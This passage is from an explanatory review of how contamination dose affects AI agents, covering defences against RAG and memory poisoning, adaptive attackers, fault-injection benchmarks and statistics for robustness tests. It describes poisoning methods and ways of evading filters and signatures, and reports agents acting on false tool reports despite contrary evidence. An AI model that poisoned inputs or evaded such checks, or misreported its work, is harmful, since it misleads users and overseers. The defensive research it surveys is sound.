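Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment, so that a combination is spoiled only if it contains at least two. If nₚ of a document's fragments are poisoned, the number of spoiled combinations is

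x = C(N, k) − C(N − nₚ, k) − nₚ × C(N − nₚ, k − 1).

The formula starts with all C(N, k) combinations and subtracts those with no poisoned fragment and those with exactly one, so x is the number with at least two. Having x below half of C(N, k) is enough to keep the document out. With five fragments, two of them poisoned, and combinations of three, x is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, which is less than 5, so the condition holds. With three poisoned fragments, x is 7 and the condition fails.

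| Fragments per combination (k) | Smallest N for two poisoned fragments | Smallest N for three poisoned fragments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 11 |

With n planted documents, the limit of one half becomes 1/(n + 1). The five-fragment example then withstands two planted documents but not three.

These conditions are weaker than RobustRAG's guarantee. They rest on the assumption about dilution and on the assumption that all combinations would agree on the results if nobody had planted anything. Pathmanathan and colleagues caution that a planted document can still be among the search results, because the usual guarantee for such votes covers a single winner and a search returns several documents.

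With five fragments in combinations of three, planted documents reached the results for at most 14% of queries, compared with up to 95% without the defence. But the search engines found fewer relevant documents. On Natural Questions, the share of queries with at least one relevant result fell from 94% to 76% for the best engine and from 55% to 18% for the weakest. Using more fragments to tolerate more poison lowers this share further. In a test on financial questions, it fell from 74% without the defence to 60% with five fragments, 45% with ten and 26% with twenty.

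RAGPart also doesn't help against a false document that is about the subject of the question. A page claiming that Berlin is the capital of France can rank well for a question about France's capital without any added text.

### Where a memory came from

An agent can also judge an input by its origin. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget to Improve*, using small agents that store lessons from past tasks and share them with other agents. Their system scores each entry by its expected usefulness minus its expected harm, divided by its size. The harm estimate depends partly on whether the entry came from the agent itself, another agent or an outside source, and whether it reads like an instruction.

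Attack success stayed near 80% without the origin check, however many poisoned entries the team added, but fell to zero with the check at every number tested, from two to fifteen. A poisoned entry is written to look useful, so scoring entries only for usefulness doesn't remove it. The check barely changed task accuracy, which was 60.5% with it and 60.4% without. On real devices that exchanged memories over a wireless link, attack success was 2% to 3% with the check and more than 60% without it.

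Wu and colleagues call the zero attack success rate structural. In their tests, poison could enter the memory only through the check, which rejected every poisoned entry. This assumes that the origin label is true. When the attacker could disguise entries as the agent's own experience, attack success rose to 30% with fifteen entries.

A cryptographic signature makes a memory's origin harder to fake. In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a server computes a signature for each new memory from its content and a secret key, and the agent ignores entries without a valid signature. The success rate of unsigned attacks fell from 93–100% to 0%. This result depends on the key staying secret and on nobody being able to obtain a signature except through the normal route.

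Attackers who were legitimate users still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time, because the server signed their false entries like any others. A signature only verifies who wrote an entry, not whether it is true. In another of Sharma's tests, an attacker only talked to the agent, which stored and signed the false claim itself. The entry reached the pool of candidates for the later question in every trial.

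Sharma therefore added a second layer. The agent retrieves 20 signed entries and produces five answers, each from five of those entries drawn at random. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label becomes the verdict. One bad entry among the 20 has a 25% chance of being in any one draw. Even if it always misleads the agent when drawn, the chance that it spoils at least three of the five answers is only 10.4%.

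| Bad signed entries | Upper limit, 20 candidates | Upper limit, ten honest entries plus the bad ones | Measured, ten honest entries plus the bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

With 20 candidates and one bad entry, the measured rate was 8.0%. But the upper limit passes 50% between two and three bad entries, when only 10% to 15% of the candidates are contaminated. That share is low because the method combines two of the simple models. The vote over five answers follows the majority model, but the calculation applies the any-hit model to each answer, assuming that one bad entry is enough to corrupt it. Drawing fewer entries at a time would move that share closer to 50% but give the agent less to read, the same trade-off as with group size in RobustRAG.

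Signatures left accuracy on clean questions at 90%, and the second layer lowered it to 85%. If Sharma divided the 80 clean trials evenly among the four set-ups, that drop is one more wrong answer out of 20. The increase in computing is clearer, because each question needs ten model calls instead of one.

### Past one half

None of the combining rules keeps its guarantee once half of the relevant inputs are bad and agree with each other. As with the six readings in the statistical example, the agent can't tell from the texts alone which half is accurate. More elaborate weights don't help, since the agent has to calculate them from the same texts.

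Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) describe *ReliabilityRAG*, a system that answers from each document separately, tests every pair of answers for contradictions, and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict. If the contradiction test is perfect, the system keeps exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half are bad. For an imperfect test, they prove a guarantee only when at most one-fifth of the documents are bad, the test's error rates are low, and the number of documents is large.

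When two sets are equally large, the system picks the one with higher-ranked documents. Rank can break the tie because it comes from outside the texts. Shen and colleagues consider it fairly reliable because search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on it because attackers can manipulate it. The better choice depends on the search engine. With the lone false article at the top of Shah and Ozgur's results, for example, using rank would favour the wrong side.

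An independent check can keep an agent reliable even when well over half of its inputs are contaminated, as the comparison with raw traffic data did for the security investigators. But an agent that always follows a check that is wrong 5% of the time will fail 5% of the time at every level of contamination. A majority vote among nine independent sources fails less often than that until about 25% of the sources are bad, and more often above that level. An operator who expects little contamination may therefore lose accuracy by adding a fairly good check and always deferring to it.

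### When the attacker adapts

RobustRAG's guarantee covers even an attacker who knows everything about the system, because the vote count doesn't depend on what the bad passages contain. Such an attacker can only get more passages into the search results or attack one of the proof's assumptions. Adding passages leaves the certified curve unchanged but moves the attack to a higher level of contamination on it. The defence therefore makes an attack require more passages, which may be enough if each extra place in the results is hard to get.

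Filters that look for signs of an attack are more fragile, since an attacker who learns to avoid those signs can raise failure back to the undefended rate without contaminating more inputs. Sharma tested a filter that looked for suspicious words, odd phrasing and unusual content, and fluent text written to avoid these signs succeeded every time. Sharma also offers a proof that no fixed filter based on content alone can guarantee protection. The argument works for filters that judge relevance and style, but it doesn't seem to cover a filter that has the right answer and can reject the false one.

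Quan and colleagues tested attackers who knew how their filter worked, and attack success rose only slightly, for instance from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. The 11% is not a worst case, because these attackers had no access to the small model that the filter uses. Quan and colleagues leave the case of attackers who can query that model as an open problem.

Attackers can also adapt by planting fewer documents. Some filters detect planted documents by their similarity to each other, and Dekel and colleagues found that such filters can fall short when there is only one. The failure rate could then be higher with one planted document than with three, and an experiment that starts at three would not show this. Defences that learn whom to trust, including some protocols for teams of agents, give an attacker a reason to behave well at first.

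If a defence makes the agent abstain whenever its sources conflict, an attacker can instead stop the agent from working. This may take only one bad input, as it did with the intrusion detectors.

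## How to run and read a dose-response experiment

To show that a threshold exists, or that a defence has moved it, an experimenter needs failure rates from several sets of runs that differ only in dose. This is hard to arrange with agents because they choose much of what they read, so their behaviour can change the dose. The resulting curve may then reflect that behaviour more than the contamination.

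### More faults without more damage

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, a large and otherwise careful experiment. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The team placed a program between the agents and their tools. This program could return errors or wrong values, delay a reply, or never reply, and it chose among these faults in proportion to how often developers had reported them in 1,774 public MCP projects.

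Two open models attempted 25 tasks in three agent frameworks, with three random seeds each. Each combination ran once without the program, once with the program passing everything through unchanged, and once with the program injecting faults, for 1,350 runs in total. The pass-through runs were the baseline, so any side effect of the program itself was the same in the baseline and fault runs. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 at baseline to 3.23 with faults.

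Within the faulty runs, however, the number of faults didn't predict the damage. Among the 366 completed runs with at least one fault, each additional fault was associated with a change of +0.06 points (95% interval −0.004 to 0.12). In most runs, the program drew a permanent fault at the agent's first tool call, and that fault affected every later call too. The number of faults therefore usually matched the number of calls, and the contaminated share of tool results was close to 100% whether a run had two faults or nine. Because the experiment compared almost no contamination with almost total contamination, it provides no evidence about the doses in between and can't show whether damage saturates early, with the first fault doing nearly all the harm.

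The number of calls also depends on the agent and the type of fault. Runs averaged 8.6 faults in one framework and 2.3 and 1.8 in the other two, mainly because the first makes more calls. Runs averaged 7.5 faults when a permanent fault silently changed the results, compared with 4.2 when the tool returned a permanent error. Agents that keep calling tools may still put together a partial answer, which could hide some of the harm from additional faults.

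The runs that happened to have no faults aren't a fair control either. Of the 450 runs in the fault condition, 55 had no faults, and they scored 6.93, compared with 2.72 for the rest. In 29 of the 55, the agent never called a tool. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.3. Such runs are more common on tasks an agent can do without tools, so they would probably have gone better anyway. The paired baseline avoids this problem. Measured against it, the runs with faults lost 5.4 points and the runs without faults lost 0.7, and the second loss must come from chance or selection because no fault occurred. Iannillo and colleagues conclude that they found an effect of exposure and not a dose-response relationship.

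### Setting the dose

In a dose-response experiment, the experimenter could set the contaminated share of tool results to 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%, and choose at random, call by call, which results to corrupt. An agent that makes more calls would still receive more corrupted results, but the expected share at each setting would be the same for every agent. A test of a customer-service agent with random tool faults came close to this design.

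The main analysis should compare runs by their assigned dose, because only the assignment is random and exposure depends on what the agent did. The results should also report exposure alongside the dose, and state what the dose is a percentage of, such as "5% of tool results".

A dose-response experiment needs to control the position of contaminated inputs as carefully as their amount. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi corrupted one tool result per problem, and in 213 of 221 trials it was the first, so their results mainly describe errors at the start of a solution. When Zhang and colleagues made search results misleading, corrupting only the first result caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B's performance. GPT-4o's performance held up much better after one bad result but collapsed when the bad results continued. If low-dose runs are contaminated only at the start and high-dose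 runs throughout, the curve mixes the effect of position with the effect of amount. Drawing the positions at random avoids this.

Each contaminated run should also have a matching clean run with the same task, model and settings. Tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and comparing runs on the same task removes most of that variation. Repeating each pair with several seeds shows how much of the remaining difference is due to chance. Chance can have a large effect near a threshold, as in the backdoor experiments.

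### Fitting a curve

Toxicologists usually summarise such data with an S-shaped curve called the log-logistic or Hill curve. For failure rates it can be written as

F(ε) = F₀ + (Fmax − F₀) / (1 + (ε₅₀/ε)ʰ).

It has four parameters:

- F₀ is the failure rate without contamination.
- Fmax is the level at which the curve flattens out. It can be well below 100% if the agent can do some tasks from memory.
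- ε₅₀ is the dose at which failure has risen halfway from F₀ to Fmax.
- h determines how abrupt the rise is. Going from 10% to 90% of the full rise takes an 81-fold increase in dose if h is 1, a ninefold increase if h is 2, and an increase of about 70% if h is 8.

At low doses, the extra failure is roughly proportional to εʰ. It therefore rises in proportion to the dose at first if h is 1, but stays small until the dose nears a threshold if h is large. If ε₅₀ is very small, failure levels off at a low dose. The table shows three curves with F₀ at 5%, Fmax at 85% and ε₅₀ at 10%.

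| Contamination (ε) | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 12.3% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 31.7% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 20% | 58.3% | 76.1% | 84.7% |
| 40% | 69.0% | 83.8% | 85.0% |

The last two columns differ by almost nine points at 5% and 20%, but by about one point or less at 1% and 40%. An experimenter who wants to measure how sharp a threshold is should therefore place several doses close to it. The clean runs and the highest dose are still needed to estimate F₀ and Fmax.

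How to choose doses and divide trials among them is well studied, but toxicologists mostly follow convention, according to Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2014), in *Optimal experimental designs for dose–response studies with continuous endpoints*. For the S-shaped curve above, Holland-Letz and Kopp-Schneider (2026), in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, recommend ten dose levels: zero, the highest feasible dose, and eight doses around the best guess of ε₅₀. These eight are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each about 2.7 times the one before. If the true ε₅₀ is about six times its guessed value and the true h is 1.6 times its guessed value, the best design with only four doses has an efficiency below 30%, so it needs more than three times as many trials as a design with the right doses. A small pilot experiment over a wide range of doses can prevent this.

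The recipe needs some adjustment for contamination. If the guess for ε₅₀ is 10%, the top two of the eight doses would be 122% and 331%, so the steps have to be smaller to keep every dose at or below 100%. An agent that reads ten documents also can't have a dose between zero and 10% in a single run. Contaminating one document in half of the runs and calling the average 5% doesn't solve this, because the failure rate would then lie halfway between the rates at zero and 10% however the agent responds to contamination. This would make the start of the curve look proportional.

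A fitted curve is also unreliable below the lowest dose tested. In the table, the curves with h = 1 and h = 3 give the same failure rate at 10% contamination, but at 1% contamination they give 12% and 5%. The formula can't describe a system whose failures become rarer again at high doses, such as a council that learns to reverse a liar's votes.

### Zero failures in twenty trials

Suppose an agent never fails in 20 trials at 5% contamination. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a rate estimated from pass-or-fail trials, goes from 0% to 16%. With no failures in n trials, its upper end is

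z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

After 100 trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the failure rate is still 3.7%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 380 trials without a failure. An operator whose agent handles thousands of tasks a day would therefore learn very little from 20 trials without a failure.

Small samples can also make a threshold appear where there is none. If there are no failures in 20 trials at one dose and three in 20 at the next, the plot seems to show the start of a steep rise. But with a constant failure rate of 7.5%, 20 trials would have no failures about 21% of the time. The trials have to be independent, too. Five repeats of each of four tasks contain less information about tasks in general than 20 different tasks do.

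In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tests statistical methods on simulated AI evaluations and warns against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. If all 20 results are successes, every new sample also contains only successes, so the interval for the failure rate is 0% to 0%.

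### Ten thresholds that average to a smooth curve

Averaging over tasks can hide thresholds, even in a very large experiment. Suppose an agent always succeeds at a task when contamination is below that task's threshold and always fails otherwise. Suppose also that there are ten tasks, with thresholds of 2%, 4%, 6%, 7%, 9%, 11%, 14%, 17%, 24% and 44%.

| Contamination (ε) | Tasks that fail | Average failure rate | Smooth curve (ε₅₀ = 10%, h = 2) |
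|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 of 10 | 0% | 1% |
| 5% | 2 of 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 9 of 10 | 90% | 94% |

No individual task's failure rate rises gradually, even though the smooth curve fits the averages almost perfectly and an h of 2 suggests a gradual rise. Repeating each task at 10% contamination would show this, because five tasks would fail every time and the other five would never fail.

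The average curve can mislead an operator who runs only one kind of task. If that task's failure rate jumps when 24% of inputs are contaminated, the average curve overstates the danger at 20% and doesn't show the jump just above it. Real tasks differ widely in sensitivity. In the MCP experiment, faults lowered the score by 19% on the unit-conversion task and by 97% on one that needed live data about computer games.

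### A cliff found after the fact

The opposite mistake is to report a threshold that the data don't establish. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-v3 in conversations with growing moral pressure, such as urgency, deception and conflicts of interest. It scored the replies on a robustness index and reported a "robustness cliff", in which replies that started below about 0.4 deteriorated rapidly under pressure, while those that started above about 0.7 remained stable.

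The index at the start is a property of the reply rather than a dose, so the cliff, if it is real, shows which replies give way but not how much pressure it takes. Jamshidi and colleagues also plotted robustness against the amount of pressure and described steep drops at high levels, but they fitted only a straight line to those curves.

They found the cut-offs 0.4 and 0.7 by searching for where the slope and spread of the results changed most. They showed that a curve in three pieces fitted the data significantly better than one straight line, but almost any bend would pass this test. For example, the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 has no threshold, yet cutting it at 0.4 and 0.7 and fitting a separate line to each piece makes the squared error 66 times smaller than with a single line. They also resampled the data to see how much the two cut-offs moved. This shows how precisely the search locates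 them, but such a search can also return stable cut-offs on a smooth curve.

A fairer test would choose the cut-offs on one half of the data, then check whether they fit the other half better than a smooth curve does. Readers can't run this test from the published results, because the table describing the three groups contains symbols such as μ₁ instead of numbers. Other figures are hard to reconcile. One table gives GPT-4o an average robustness of 0.46, the lowest of the three models, and another gives it 0.93 after stress, the highest. The models' performance may drop suddenly at some point, but these results are very weak evidence that it does.

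### Fixed and re-optimised attacks

Two careful experimenters can also get different curves from the same agent if one uses the same attack at every dose and the other looks for the best attack at each dose. Suppose only two attacks exist. Attack A relies on a single persuasive document, and extra copies add little. Attack B relies on documents that support each other, so it is weak until there are several.

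| Planted documents | Success of A | Success of B | Best attack at this dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 35% | 70% | 70% |

The agent seems to saturate early under attack A and to have a threshold under attack B. The last column shows what an operator faces if the attacker can adapt, which corresponds to the maximum-bias curve in robust statistics. An experimenter who develops an attack with five documents and then reuses it with one would wrongly conclude that a single document is nearly harmless, when a different single document would succeed 30% of the time.

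The worst-case curve cannot fall as the dose grows, because an attacker who may contaminate more inputs can always choose to contaminate fewer. If the measured attack success rate falls, as it did when Fasolino corrupted all three passages instead of two, the experiment has measured the effect of a particular contamination procedure, not the worst case. A fixed procedure is still the right choice for studying everyday faults, which don't adapt to the agent.

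Re-optimising can inflate the measured success rate. If an experimenter tries 20 attacks on 20 tasks each, and every attack has a true success rate of 10%, the best of them will typically appear to succeed about 25% of the time, so the winning attack needs a second test on fresh tasks. The search effort should also be the same at every dose, or the curve will partly reflect where the experimenter tried hardest.

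### What tests at a single dose can show

Many robustness tests have only one contaminated condition. In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues paired each of 50 clean tasks with 12 altered versions, each with one kind of change to one input. The average score fell by 21.8% on professional tasks and by 26.4% on tasks in ordinary software. This is good evidence that small changes do harm, and it helps show which inputs are most sensitive. But two points can't show the shape of the dose-response curve, because a straight line, a threshold and early saturation can all pass through them.

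The size of a change can't be used as the dose. Xu and colleagues made four kinds of change to one model's tools. The smallest, the rewritten tool descriptions, lowered success by 21 percentage points, while removing a whole tool lowered it by five. Plotting success against the size of the change would suggest that more contamination is safer. However, the four kinds of change were made to different tasks, and one kind has only six cases.

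Each version of a task also ran only once per model. Claude Opus 5 solved eight of the 25 clean software tasks (32%, with an interval of 17% to 52%). All 12 comparisons for that model use the same clean runs, so if it did well on those runs by luck, every kind of change looks more harmful than it is.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also used a single designated fault per run, so its 1,191 faulty runs can't show how failure changes with dose. It helps interpret failures at a single dose. In one type of case, an airline's booking tool falsely reports that it has changed a reservation, and the agent can discover this by looking the reservation up again. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those, they had already seen the unchanged reservation and disregarded it. In the other 84, they hadn't looked before relying on the report; they saw the unchanged reservation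 afterwards in 27 runs and never saw it in 57.

The mix of these failures could change with the dose. When more inputs are bad, an agent has fewer chances to find a good one, so failure may rise even if the agent weighs evidence just as well. The mix can change at a fixed dose too. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the same agent on the same case saw the contrary evidence in time in some runs and late or never in others. When He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to look the reservation up again, reliance on the false report rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. An experimenter who changed both the dose and the tools' wording could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a dose threshold.

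SSCBench also shows a problem with using language models to score the runs. For 120 faulty runs and 40 clean ones, He and colleagues compared the verdicts of several automatic judges with those of people. One judge was a language model that had been told what the fault was. It scored 20 faulty runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault, but reported that the agent had done so in 16 of them. It made the same mistake in only five of 32 clean runs. With this judge, an agent that resisted every fault would seem to fail 16% of the time with no contamination and 80% of the time when every run contained a fault.

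Arawjo advises against running statistical tests on a judge's raw scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people, and recommends correcting them with a human-labelled sample. For a dose-response curve, that sample should include runs at every dose, because a judge that is accurate on clean runs may be much less accurate on contaminated ones.
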